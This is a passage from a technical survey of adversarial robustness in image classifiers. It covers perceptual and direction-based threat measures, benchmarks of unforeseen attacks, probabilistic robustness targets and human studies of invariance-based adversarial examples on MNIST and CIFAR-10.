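The first two networks have the same design and come from the same researchers. The one trained against L2 does 13 points worse than the other under L-infinity and 39 points better under L1. As *S2O* (2026), a paper on adversarial training, points out, accuracy against all the norms together cannot exceed the lowest accuracy against any one of them, so for the first network it is at most 4.4%. The network in the last row, from *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), does worse than the L2-trained network in every column, but the two differ in more than the norms used in training, so this is not evidence that joint training fails.

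The size of these gaps depends on the budgets. Scionis and colleagues tested eleven CIFAR-10 networks that were trained against L-infinity and had some robustness to it. Their L1 accuracy was 36 to 59 points lower than their L-infinity accuracy. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) compared ten L-infinity models and found an average drop of 23.5 points from L-infinity to the worst norm, but it used older attacks and L1 budgets of 10 or less, so it is weaker evidence about how far robustness can fall. *S2O* reports results at two sets of budgets. Both have an L1 limit of 12, but the L-infinity limit is 2/255 in one and 8/255 in the other. Setting a target with three norms therefore requires justifying three budgets, and the formula for $R_{\max}$ does not provide that justification.

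### Distances that imitate human vision

Another approach is to permit any change that people would not notice. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, approximated this set with LPIPS, the learned distance that Voráček and Hein later used for certificates. A neural network processes both images, and LPIPS compares its internal responses. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of responses from all layers, rescaled so that large layers do not dominate, the distance is

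$$d(x_1, x_2) = \|\phi(x_1) - \phi(x_2)\|_2$$

A slight warp or colour shift can change many pixel values by large amounts while barely changing the network responses that LPIPS compares. A single LPIPS budget can therefore include changes that would otherwise need separate families. It still excludes some visible changes that don't affect the true label, such as some stickers.

Laidlaw and colleagues trained a network against attacks limited by LPIPS and tested it on five other attacks: L2, L-infinity, warping, recolouring and changes to an image's JPEG encoding. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the network kept 32.5% accuracy when the attacker could choose any of the five, though it had trained on none of them. A network trained against L2 attacks kept 12.3%, and one trained against L-infinity attacks kept 0.5%. This is good evidence that training on a broad set of changes helps against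 kinds of change left out of training. But robustness was still low, and their strongest LPIPS attack reduced the accuracy of the most robust classifier they studied to 2.4%.

The main objection, from Mangal and colleagues, is that an attacker can fool the network that computes such a distance. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, write that all neural perceptual distances have this weakness. The network can give a small distance to an image that people would label differently, so that the permitted set includes a change that should alter the answer. It can also give a large distance to an image that looks the same, which leaves a real attack out of the set.

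Laidlaw and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate how noticeable seven kinds of adversarial change were, and LPIPS correlated well with their ratings. This supports LPIPS as a measure for those kinds of change, but an attacker can search for exceptions where it disagrees with human judgement. Such exceptions matter less for training, where LPIPS only has to produce varied and mostly harmless examples, than for a guarantee. A guarantee would need a distance without them, which would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier.

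### Using direction to separate safe from unsafe changes

Muthukumar and colleagues avoid a learned distance. They start from the observation that two changes of equal length can have very different effects, because one moves the image towards another class and the other does not. Their measure, Projected Displacement, estimates the dangerous directions from training images of other classes:

$$d_{\text{PD}}(x, \delta) = \max_{\tilde{x}}\ \frac{\max(\langle \delta, u\rangle,\, 0)}{\beta\,\|\tilde{x} - x\|_2}, \qquad u = \frac{\tilde{x} - x}{\|\tilde{x} - x\|_2}$$

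Here $\tilde{x}$ is a training image with a different label from $x$, and $u$ is the unit vector pointing from $x$ to $\tilde{x}$. The product $\langle \delta, u\rangle$ measures how far the change $\delta$ goes in that direction. The formula divides this product by $\beta$ times the distance from $x$ to $\tilde{x}$, where $\beta$ is normally one half, and takes the largest result over all such vectors. With 50 representative images from each class, ImageNet gives nearly 50,000 vectors for every input.

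Suppose an image from another class is 100 units away. A change of 50 units straight towards it has a threat of 1. A change of 50 units at 60 degrees to that direction has a threat of 0.5 from that image, and one at right angles or directly away has a threat of zero. All these changes have the same norm.

Muthukumar and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a rose hip and four changes, each with an L-infinity size of 240/255. A change in colour saturation (threat 0.38), random noise (0.82) and motion blur (1.30) all leave the rose hip recognisable. The fourth change (3.16) turns the photograph into an image of another class.

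They tested the measure on 30 styles of corruption, such as blur, noise and snow, each at five levels of severity, for 150 in total. They applied each corruption to 5,000 ImageNet photographs and compared its average threat with that of changes that alter the label. They set the limit at 1, about half the average threat of the label-changing group. Most corruptions fell below it, although many were as large as the label-changing changes when measured by L-infinity. DreamSim, a neural distance trained on human judgements of similarity, separated the two groups about as well but depends on a large pretrained vision model. The separation is approximate, since the blurred rose hip would exceed the limit despite keeping its label.

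The label-changing group was also easy to detect, because Muthukumar and colleagues made each change by replacing a whole photograph with an unrelated one of another class. The test does not include much subtler edits, such as turning a 7 into a 1 with one or two strokes. The researchers prove that a perfect classifier keeps its answer for every change with a threat of at most 1, but only for an ideal version of the measure that uses the true label of every possible image. The practical version uses only the directions towards a sample of training images, so it can miss a dangerous direction.

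Muthukumar and colleagues also tested six ImageNet models from RobustBench on changes that were both within 16/255 under L-infinity and low in threat. The best model's accuracy rose from 25% under L-infinity alone to 32%. The lowest-ranked model's accuracy rose from 4% to 17%, which moved it up one place. Removing changes from the permitted set cannot lower a model's true robust accuracy, so the rise does not show that the removed changes were unsafe. Part of the rise may also reflect a weak attack, because they ran standard AutoAttack and then projected its results into the smaller set. They acknowledge that attacks adapted to the new set often give lower accuracy. The experiment also left out the large but harmless blurs and noise that had motivated the threat measure.

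### Changes held back from training

The methods so far require someone to describe the permitted changes in advance. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) instead builds a benchmark from attacks that a defence should not have trained on. It compares the problem to online advertising, where advertisers alter their ads to get past blockers trained on earlier ones.

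The benchmark has six attacks. One makes L1 changes, one warps the image, and one alters its JPEG encoding. The other three cover parts of the image with fog, snow or a textured pattern. The attacker optimises the details of each attack instead of drawing them at random. Optimised snowflakes were fainter than those in heavy random snowfall, but they exposed the models' weaknesses more effectively.

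These attacks have no common unit of size, so Kang and colleagues calibrated them by difficulty. For each attack $A$, they trained networks specifically against it and recorded the best accuracy anyone could expect at each size $\epsilon_k$, which they call $\text{ATA}$. A model $M$ then receives the score

$$\text{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{Acc}(A, \epsilon_k, M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{ATA}(A, \epsilon_k)}$$

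where $\text{Acc}$ is the model's accuracy under the attack. A score of 100 means that the model does as well as networks trained for that attack. The smallest sizes barely affect a specially trained network. The largest either reduce its accuracy below 25% or produce images that confuse people. The range matters because one L2-trained network seemed to resist warping at small sizes and failed at larger ones.

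Some of their results for the 100-class ImageNet subset are below. The last column averages the scores for the six held-back attacks.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Score on the attack used in training | Score on held-back attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | n/a | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L2, 9.4 | 76.8% | 88.5 | 50.7 |

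Training against one norm transfers partly to other attacks. Even the weaker L-infinity network scores three times as high as the ordinary one, but the best L2 network achieves only about half of what training against the specific attack would. Raising the L-infinity budget from 4/255 to 16/255 improved the score on L-infinity attacks by 17 points and lowered the score on the others by almost 5, so choosing a network by its L-infinity score alone would have meant choosing the one that was worse on the other attacks. L2 training also had the advantage in the 2026 results of Scionis and colleagues, where the L2-trained network lost less under unfamiliar norms than its L-infinity counterpart.

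Brown and colleagues removed the list of allowed changes in a 2018 challenge on unrestricted adversarial examples. As Laidlaw and colleagues describe its threat model, an attack succeeds with any input that people would assign to one class and the classifier assigns to another. The attacker can paste in a large sticker or take a new photograph, as Goodfellow did with the apple in a mesh bag. This is close to what a security researcher would want, but scoring can't be automated because people have to decide what each submitted image shows.

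### Scoring every size of change

Even with a longer list of changes, a budget must still be chosen. Borji proposes dropping the budget and plotting a model's accuracy against the size of the change, as psychologists plot human performance against stimulus strength. Any change that preserves the true label would count, whether or not it is visible, and a fully robust model would be accurate at every size. Borji illustrates the idea with hypothetical curves but does not turn them into a score or explain how to find the point at which a change alters the true label.

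Scionis and colleagues measured such curves for norm-bounded changes, and their results support the complaint about fixed budgets. When they ranked 20 CIFAR-10 defences with AutoAttack at a range of L2 budgets, 17 moved by at least five places. They propose a score based on the area under the whole curve. This area equals the average size of the smallest change found that makes the model err, counting zero for images it already gets wrong. If $d(x; f)$ is that smallest change for model $f$ on image $x$, their Defense Optimality Index can be written as

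$$\text{DOI}(f) = \frac{\sum_x d(x; f)}{\sum_x \max_g d(x; g)}$$

where $g$ runs over all the models in the comparison. A model scores 1 if no other model resists larger changes on any image.

The index ranks some networks differently from accuracy at the standard budget. Under L-infinity, the network with the highest index, 0.877, kept 66.7% accuracy at that budget, while another with an index of 0.838 kept 67.9%. Neither ranking is correct for every defender. Suppose one model resists changes of up to 9 levels on every image, while another resists up to 18 levels on half of its images and none on the rest. Both average 9 levels, but a defender whose attackers can manage 8 levels should choose the first, and one whose attackers can manage 10 should choose the second. Scionis and colleagues accept that the choice between defences should depend on which sizes of change matter in use.

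Their score also counts the original label as correct at every perturbation size until the last model fails on the last image, even if people would no longer give that label. A model can therefore gain credit for excessive invariance, and without a budget, the score lacks the only limit meant to prevent this.

### Longer lists and real attackers

Apart from the unrestricted challenge, these proposals mainly widen the threat model by allowing the attacker more actions. They still assume that the attacker starts from a test image and usually knows the whole model, and they don't count the resources needed to build an attack. A defence that does well on all five of Laidlaw and colleagues' attacks may still fail against an attacker who chooses a different photograph.

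The kinds of change on the lists also reflect what is convenient to compute. Kang and colleagues wanted attacks that were fast, worked on any image and could be optimised with gradients. Optimised snow meets these conditions, but no attacker can control where snowflakes fall in front of a camera. A short list of the tricks that phishers and video pirates already use would be closer to a real threat model than a long list of norms and weather effects. For pirated video, the limit on changes would be how much distortion viewers will tolerate.

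Training a network to handle changes that no attacker can make lowers its accuracy on the changes attackers can make. The network that Tramèr and Boneh trained on two attacks was about five percentage points less accurate against L-infinity attacks than the one trained only on those attacks. A defender who knows that only one kind of change is possible gains nothing in return for this loss. Losing a few points for wider protection is more reasonable when the defender doesn't know what attackers will try.

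The held-back tests are the most useful of these ideas for a defender who expects attackers to adapt. Their estimates are reliable only to the extent that the excluded changes resemble what attackers do next, and they lose their value once developers train on the benchmark. Kang and colleagues ask developers not to do this, but developers can anticipate an attack once it is published, so the benchmark needs new attacks from time to time.

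## Rare failure on average as the target

Even if the permitted set includes more kinds of change, the formula still takes the maximum loss over the set, so the model fails on an input if any one permitted change causes an error. This makes sense when an attacker is searching for such a change. But a scanner that blurs a slide does so by accident, so a hospital would want to know how often blurred slides are misread.

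Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) make this case in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* with images of colorectal tissue in nine classes. A standard network, ResNet-18, labelled 90.68% of the unaltered images correctly. Its average accuracy fell to 66.03% under random defocus and to 40.20% under random motion blur. The larger ResNet-50 was more accurate on unaltered images but reached only 40.74% under motion blur. These failures can occur without an attacker, and a test limited to tiny pixel changes would not measure them.

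### Why errors in noise imply errors nearby

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that adversarial examples and errors on randomly corrupted images have the same source. They make noisy copies of one correctly classified image by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every input value, assuming the noise does not change the true label. The model misclassifies a share $\mu$ of these copies.

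The simplest case is a flat boundary at distance $r$ from the image, with every point beyond it an error (a half-space). Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. However many input values there are, that part is a single number from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the model errs when it exceeds $r$. Therefore

$$\mu = 1 - \Phi(r/\sigma) \qquad\text{and}\qquad r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$$

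where $\Phi$ is the cumulative bell curve. For an error rate of 1%, the boundary is 2.33$\sigma$ away. A whole noise vector is much longer than that, because it adds up $d$ independent values and has a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the typical length is 5.54, while the nearest error is only 0.23 away. In three dimensions the typical length would be 0.17, so the noise would usually be shorter than the distance to the error.

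The distance to the boundary grows very slowly as the error rate falls. It is 0.48 at one error in a million and 0.60 at one in a billion. For the distance to reach 5.54, the error rate would have to fall to about $10^{-669}$.

Real networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested how well the formula fits them. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. On several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, most images lay close to the predicted line, but the formula is only an estimate. For a photograph of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies were classified as "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula predicts a poodle error at distance 0.25, and PGD found one at 0.19. It also found an error with a different label at 0.024. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues departs from the formula in the other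 direction, because it became more resistant to small changes without doing better in noise.

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives an exact result for noisy images instead of clean ones. If $\mu$, the error rate on noisy copies of an image, is below one half, then at least half of those copies lie within $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ of an error, whatever the shape of the error region. (Randomised smoothing uses the same expression for its certified radius, but that radius certifies the result of a vote over many noisy copies.) To keep most noisy copies at least 0.5 away from any error when $\sigma = 0.1$, a model may err on at most about one copy in 3.5 million. Networks err far more often than this. One that Ford and colleagues trained on noise with $\sigma = 0.15$ reached 99.9% accuracy on its noisy training images and 77.5% on noisy test images.

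This is a good reason to measure accuracy in noise, which also takes far less compute than searching for the worst case. Several published defences that attackers had already broken were no better in noise than an undefended network, so a simple noise test would have cast doubt on them. But the half-space calculation also shows that even a very low average failure rate leaves errors close to the input.

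### Correct on all but a fraction of the ball

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, turn the average view into a target. They choose a distribution of changes $\delta$, such as the uniform distribution over the ball, and a tolerance $\rho$. An image counts as a failure only if more than a share $\rho$ of the changes cause an error. The quantity to make small is

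$$\Pr_{(x,y)}\Big[\Pr_{\delta}\big[F(x+\delta)\neq y\big] > \rho\Big]$$

With $\rho = 0.01$, a model may be wrong on 1% of the ball around an image and still pass. With $\rho = 0$, the target is the usual robust error, except that it ignores sets of errors that have probability zero.

Their main argument is that worst-case training gives up a lot of ordinary accuracy to guard against rare events. Suppose the two classes are Gaussian clouds and the perturbations lie in an L2 ball of radius $\epsilon$. The best linear classifier for the worst case has to withstand a shift of the full $\epsilon$ towards the boundary. If errors are allowed on a share $\rho$ of the ball's volume, the classifier has to withstand only a shift equal to the distance from the centre of the ball to a flat cut that slices off that share. In 3,072 dimensions with $\rho = 0.01$, that distance is about 0.042$\epsilon$.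 For any fixed tolerance above zero, the loss of ordinary accuracy therefore shrinks towards zero as the dimension grows, whereas the loss from the worst-case target does not. This follows from the same half-space geometry as before, which also means that a model can meet the target while making errors less than a twentieth of the way from the centre of the ball to its edge.

Robey and colleagues add that worst-case learning can need many more training examples. Hanneke and Shaeiri's theorem has since weakened this point, but their method outputs a majority vote, which may not be a rule in the original class. It is still an open question whether learners that must return a rule from that class need many more examples. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2022) studies probabilistic targets for such learners, on the grounds that a worst-case adversary "may be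 too strong and unnatural".

Robey and colleagues train for the target by drawing random changes to each image and minimising the average loss over the worst share $\rho$ of them. This average is called conditional value at risk, a measure borrowed from finance. The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255. An image passes if the model is right on at least 99% of random changes.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on random changes | Images that pass | Accuracy under PGD |
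|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 91.3% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.4% | 84.2% | 82.3% | 47.1% |
| Probabilistic | 93.8% | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |

The probabilistic method kept nearly all of the ordinary accuracy and beat every other method on its own target by more than five points, but it did as badly against PGD as ordinary training did.

Mu and Lim (2025) object in *Get Global Guarantees* that somebody has to justify the tolerance, and that no finite sample can establish that a model meets it. A tester can only say that the model probably does, which introduces a second tolerance, for the chance that the test is wrong. Testing for very rare failures also takes a large sample. To be 95% confident that a model fails on fewer than one in a million random changes to an image, a tester needs to try about three million changes without an error.

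### Averages between the mean and the maximum

A tolerance ignores the failures below it, however bad they are. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, instead give every failure some weight and let a number $q$ control how much. If $L(\delta)$ is the loss after the change $\delta$, their measure for one image is

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[L(\delta)^q\big]\Big)^{1/q}$$

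This measure equals the mean loss when $q = 1$ and approaches the maximum loss as $q$ grows. Suppose the loss is 0.1 almost everywhere and 10 on one change in a million. The measure is then 0.10 at $q = 1$, 2.5 at $q = 10$ and 8.7 at $q = 100$. Rice and colleagues think the robustness people want very likely lies between the mean and the maximum.

The result is hard to estimate when $q$ is large, because rare bad changes dominate it and random sampling mostly misses them. Rice and colleagues use a sampler that starts with random changes and gradually favours those with higher loss. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at $q = 1{,}000$, the sampler estimated 4.99, while 500 random samples gave 1.22. The table below gives the sampler's estimates for three networks, with changes of up to 0.03 per colour value. The last column is the loss that PGD found.

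| Training | $q=1$ | $q=10$ | $q=100$ | $q=1{,}000$ | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.45 | 0.84 | 2.72 | 4.99 | 18.14 |
| Random changes | 0.41 | 0.55 | 1.49 | 3.14 | 14.24 |
| Adversarial | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.41 |

Training on random changes is best up to $q = 10$, and adversarial training is best from $q = 100$. A hospital or a car maker can't work out from the mathematics which $q$ to use. Robey and colleagues make this criticism and prefer $\rho$ because its meaning is plain. In their tests, only 74.8% of images passed with a network trained on the measure based on $q$, fewer than with ordinary training.

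### Which training makes failures rare

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 229 models on seven datasets in *PRBench* and concluded that the target of rare failure mostly does not need its own training methods. Adversarial training generally produced higher probabilistic robustness than the methods designed for it. Models trained only on randomly drawn changes also fell to nearly zero accuracy under strong attacks. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a hybrid method, which targets probabilistic robustness but uses training examples found by PGD, kept 44.0% accuracy under AutoAttack.

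The conclusion depends on which images are counted. *PRBench* scores only the images that a model classifies correctly before any change, while Robey and colleagues count every test image. The *PRBench* score therefore leaves out the hardest images for a model with low clean accuracy. Multiplying that score by clean accuracy, as in the fourth column below, counts the excluded images as failures. The figures are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with random changes of up to 0.03, and an image again passes if the model classifies it correctly under at least 99% of those changes.

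| Training | Clean accuracy | Pass, of images first classified correctly | Pass, of all images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 89.8% | 85.2% | 0% |
| Random changes | 94.2% | 94.9% | 89.4% | 0% |
| Robey and colleagues' method | 89.9% | 92.6% | 83.2% | 0% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 98.0% | 82.2% | 46.3% |

Adversarial training drops from first to last in the ranking. *PRBench* defends excluding misclassified images by arguing that a model that is consistently wrong about an image is not robust on it. That is true, but the formula of Robey and colleagues compares each answer with the original label, so the model already gets no credit for such an image. The share of all images is the right figure for someone who wants failures to be rare in use, because excluding a misread scan from the count does not help the patient.

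Adversarial training has an advantage when the noise is larger. At 0.12 per colour value, four times the size used in training, the same adjustment gives an average accuracy of about 80% for the adversarially trained network and 66% for the network trained on random changes.

In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) look for a compromise. They draw adversarial examples at random, with harmful and nearby ones more likely, and give slightly less weight to those with the highest loss. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the score under random changes of size 0.2 rose from 77.0% with standard adversarial training to 80.6%, while accuracy under PGD fell from 45.8% to 32.5%. Without the reduced weight, the two figures were 79.8% and 32.2%, so most of the change came from how the method draws its examples. On a larger CIFAR-100 network, however, the reduced weight added about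 three points to the score under random changes.

Nearly all of these experiments use uniform or Gaussian noise, which is easy to sample but poorly represents the distortions found in real photographs. On the tissue images, the same ResNet-18 scored 77.0% under random changes in colour saturation and 40.2% under motion blur. A failure rate therefore means little without the distribution used to measure it, and somebody has to check that this distribution matches the distortions produced by the cameras or scanners in use.

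### What repeated tries do to a rare failure

For a security researcher, a failure rate is the chance that one random try succeeds. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

At a failure rate of one in a million, this gives:

| Tries | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 693,000 | 50% |
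| 3,000,000 | 95% |

A program that makes 1,000 attempts per second can make three million attempts in 50 minutes. Once the program finds a failure, the attacker can reuse it and share it with others.

Limits on access can make rare failures much harder to exploit. If a platform closes an account after 100 failed uploads, each account has a one in 10,000 chance of success, and the attacker can expect to lose thousands of accounts first. But this protects only against blind guessing. An attacker who learns from each answer needs far fewer tries, and one attack on ImageNet typically needed 328 queries. An attacker with a copy of the model can search for failures without uploading anything, so the limit doesn't apply.

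An attacker who has the gradient may need only one step to find an error. If the boundary is flat and the failure rate in noise is one in a million, an error lies 4.75$\sigma$ away in the direction of the gradient. The same happened in practice with a network from Robey and colleagues. It was right on at least 99% of random changes for 88.6% of test images, but PGD still found an error on more than 99% of all test images. Ford and colleagues, whose work provides much of the support for the average view, themselves conclude that a model that errs on randomly corrupted images is already insecure.

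A low average failure rate is a suitable target when the inputs don't depend on the model's mistakes, as with camera shake or a worn scanner, and when the harm from separate failures adds up. The number of inputs then matters as much as the rate. For a service that handles ten million images a day, one failure in a million means ten failures a day, which may be acceptable for sorting holiday photographs but not for braking. The failures should also be close to independent. If a car's camera misreads a particular sign whenever the evening sun is behind the sign, every car on that road will have the same failure, even though the average rate over all roads may be low.

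The worst-case target fits when an attacker benefits from an error, can control the input precisely enough to cause it, and can either find it easily or reuse one that someone else found. Many attackers meet only some of these conditions. For them, the useful measure is the probability of success within the number of tries they can make, using the best search method available to them. Neither the failure rate on random inputs nor the worst point in a perturbation ball gives that probability.

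## Do small perturbations leave the true label unchanged?

Most robustness scores compare a model's answer on an altered image with the original image's label. This is fair only if people would still give the altered image that label. Several groups have tested this by showing people the altered images.

### A new label and an old answer

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, studied an error that the standard test can't detect. An attacker alters a picture enough to give it a new true label, and the model keeps its old answer. They call the altered picture an invariance-based adversarial example. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, limited the size of the change. With $F$ for the model's answer and $F^*$ for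 the true label, a change $\delta$ to a correctly classified input $x$ must satisfy

$$F(x+\delta) = F(x), \qquad F^*(x+\delta) \neq F^*(x), \qquad \|\delta\| \leq \epsilon$$

Without a limit on the size of the change, an attacker could replace a picture of an 8 with any ordinary picture that the model already mistakes for an 8. People must also recognise some class in the result, so a picture too distorted to identify doesn't count.

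Jacobsen and colleagues describe an MNIST classifier that turns each pixel black or white, depending on whether its value exceeds 0.5, before classifying the digit. Most pixels in MNIST are close to 0 or 1, so small changes rarely matter and the classifier does very well under the L-infinity norm. But thresholding can make a picture that people read as a 4 identical to a 1 if the 4's extra strokes are slightly too faint to cross the threshold.

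A nearly perfect model can be both too sensitive and too invariant. Jacobsen and colleagues considered points on two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. Their classifier measures a point's distance from the centre but ignores 10 of the coordinates, which hardly affects its accuracy on random test points. If an attacker takes a point on the outer sphere and moves some of its length into the ignored coordinates, the classifier wrongly switches to "inner". If the attacker instead adds length in those coordinates to a point on the inner sphere until it reaches the outer sphere, the classifier still answers "inner", which is now wrong. A test that checks only for changed answers would find the errors that begin on the outer sphere but miss those that begin on the inner one.

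### Why one distance can't separate harmless from harmful changes

Tramèr and colleagues trace the problem to the distance used to define "small". They call a distance aligned with human judgement if every input with the same true label as $x$ is closer to $x$ than any input with a different one. Pixel distances fail this test. In one ImageNet photograph, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple is a change of L2 length 19, yet random noise of the same length is imperceptible. A perturbation budget of 19 therefore requires the model to keep the label "goldfinch" after either change. A smaller budget excludes both changes, so a model can meet it and still misclassify the noisy photograph. The same problem arises in any collection of photographs with small objects, because covering a small object takes only a small change.

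A better distance would help, but a perfectly aligned one, under which every image is closer to images of its own class than to any others, would already solve the classification task. Someone with such a distance could store one example of each class and correctly label every new image by finding the nearest example. Conversely, someone with a perfect classifier could define such a distance as 0 between images that get the same label and 1 between images that don't.

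This proof uses a strict definition of alignment, under which any two pictures of cats, however different, must be closer to each other than either is to any picture of a dog. A perturbation ball only needs a distance that works near each original photograph. Such a distance would solve the narrower problem of labelling images close to ones whose labels are known, and the proof doesn't rule out one that does this fairly well.

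### Digits that people relabelled

Tramèr and colleagues then measured how often the true label changes on MNIST. Their program takes a digit, slightly rotates, shifts and resizes the training images of other digits, and finds one that is close to the original. For the L-infinity norm, it then moves every pixel of the original as far towards that image as the budget allows. Another version changes only about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the L-infinity budget.

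Forty evaluators each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. The researchers counted a label as changed only if at least 70% of the evaluators chose the same new digit. The evaluators were reliable, since they agreed unanimously on 98 of 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% of them agreed on the other two.

| Permitted change | Made by | Digits with a new label |
|---|---|---|
| A few pixels, by any amount | Program | 55% |
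| L-infinity, 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| L-infinity, 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| L-infinity, 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| L-infinity, 0.4 | Hand | 88% |

The large gap between the last two rows means that the program missed many label changes. At a budget of 0.4, nearly every ball contains a picture that people would read as a different digit, but an automated search may find one in only a small share of the balls.

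In 2019, Zhang, Chen and colleagues published a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at a budget of 0.4. It gave the original label for 96% of the program's 100 altered digits but agreed with the human evaluators on only 63%. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with them 12% of the time. A network that never changed its answer would do about the same, since people relabelled 37% of the first set and 88% of the second. Mangal and colleagues proved a theorem that turns certified accuracy into a guarantee against attackers. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the true label is constant within each ball. The altered digits violate that assumption, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing at this budget.

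Other defended networks had the same weakness. Tramèr and colleagues tested five of them, along with an ordinary network, on the program's digits that people had relabelled. At 0.3, the ordinary network matched the people's labels on 33% of these digits, while the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues matched none. At 0.4, the figures were 51% and 16%. The samples are small, with only 21 of the 100 digits relabelled at 0.3, and the ordinary network also did poorly. But all five defended networks did worse than the ordinary one on all three sets of digits, which is unlikely to be chance.

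A follow-up, *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023), found that the program sometimes gets the new label wrong, and used labels from people instead. The rates in the table also come from people, so this doesn't affect them. The follow-up reports fairly high robustness to both kinds of adversarial example when a network trains on both at once, but not when it trains on one after the other. A network can therefore learn to respond to changes that alter the true label if people label the changed examples.

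### Why ordinary test scores don't reveal the problem

A network can classify the test set almost perfectly while ignoring changes that turn one digit into another. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with features that are too robust. In their simplified task, the true label is +1 or −1, and each input has a feature $x_1$ that equals half the label and defines it. Another feature, $x_2$, is +1 or −1 and is almost unrelated to the label in the world at large. Each input also has many weak, noisy features, which make ordinary classifiers too sensitive.

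Collecting a dataset changes these relationships, because people who build datasets leave out strange cases, and an incidental feature can then become a good predictor. In the model, $x_2$ agrees with the true label in the collected data with probability about $1 - \alpha/2$, where $\alpha$ is small. If $\alpha$ is 0.02, a classifier that uses only $x_2$ is right about 99% of the time. An L-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.99 can't turn $x_2$ from +1 to −1, so robust accuracy is also about 99%. But a change of just over 0.5, which is within that budget, reverses the sign of $x_1$, which alone determines the true label. The classifier's prediction stays the same because it ignores $x_1$.

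MNIST has at least one feature like this. The number of pixels brighter than one half is generally a poor predictor of whether a digit is an 8. In MNIST it is a fairly good one, even with noise of 0.4, because the digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white. The test set comes from the same collection, so it contains none of the images on which the feature would mislead a classifier.

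This explanation suggests that varying the irrelevant features during training would help. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks against an attacker who rotates and shifts each digit before adding noise. These networks agreed with people more often on the altered digits, but those trained with large noise budgets still did worse than the ordinary network.

### CIFAR-10 at the standard budget

MNIST is especially open to this criticism because its budgets are unusually large. A budget of 0.4 is 102 levels on the 255-level scale of CIFAR-10, where the standard budget is 8 levels. With that budget, an attacker can dim a white stroke to 60% of full brightness and draw a new one at 40%. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only dataset on which networks had become robust to sizable changes. They predicted that the problem would appear elsewhere as networks improved.

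Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested this on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Their network, which still led RobustBench in April 2026 with 73.7% robust accuracy, misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions of these images and said how confident they were. The researchers counted an image as valid if two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one human rater gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid.

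For about 39% of the invalid images, most human raters saw the same wrong class that the network predicted. The rest were too unclear to show any class. An image that now looks like a deer has a new true label, so a network that classifies it as a deer is right. An unclear image has no right answer, so we learn little about the network from a wrong answer on it. Invalid images make up 7.3% of the test set, and those that clearly changed class make up 2.8%, or about 280 images.

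Removing the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated human accuracy on the whole attacked test set. They assumed that people would be right on the 7,371 images that the network had classified correctly, and added the average number that human raters got right among the others. This method gives 90.5% for people and 85.3% for GPT-4.

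The human estimate is close to a limit that they had derived separately. They trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitted the formula

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $L$ is the loss under attack, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training images. The last two terms shrink to zero as the network and dataset grow, but $E$ remains. For synthetic images of perfect quality, they estimated $E$ at 0.48. A line fitted to their networks' results converts this loss to an accuracy of 89.8%. Even approaching human performance would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors of the time.

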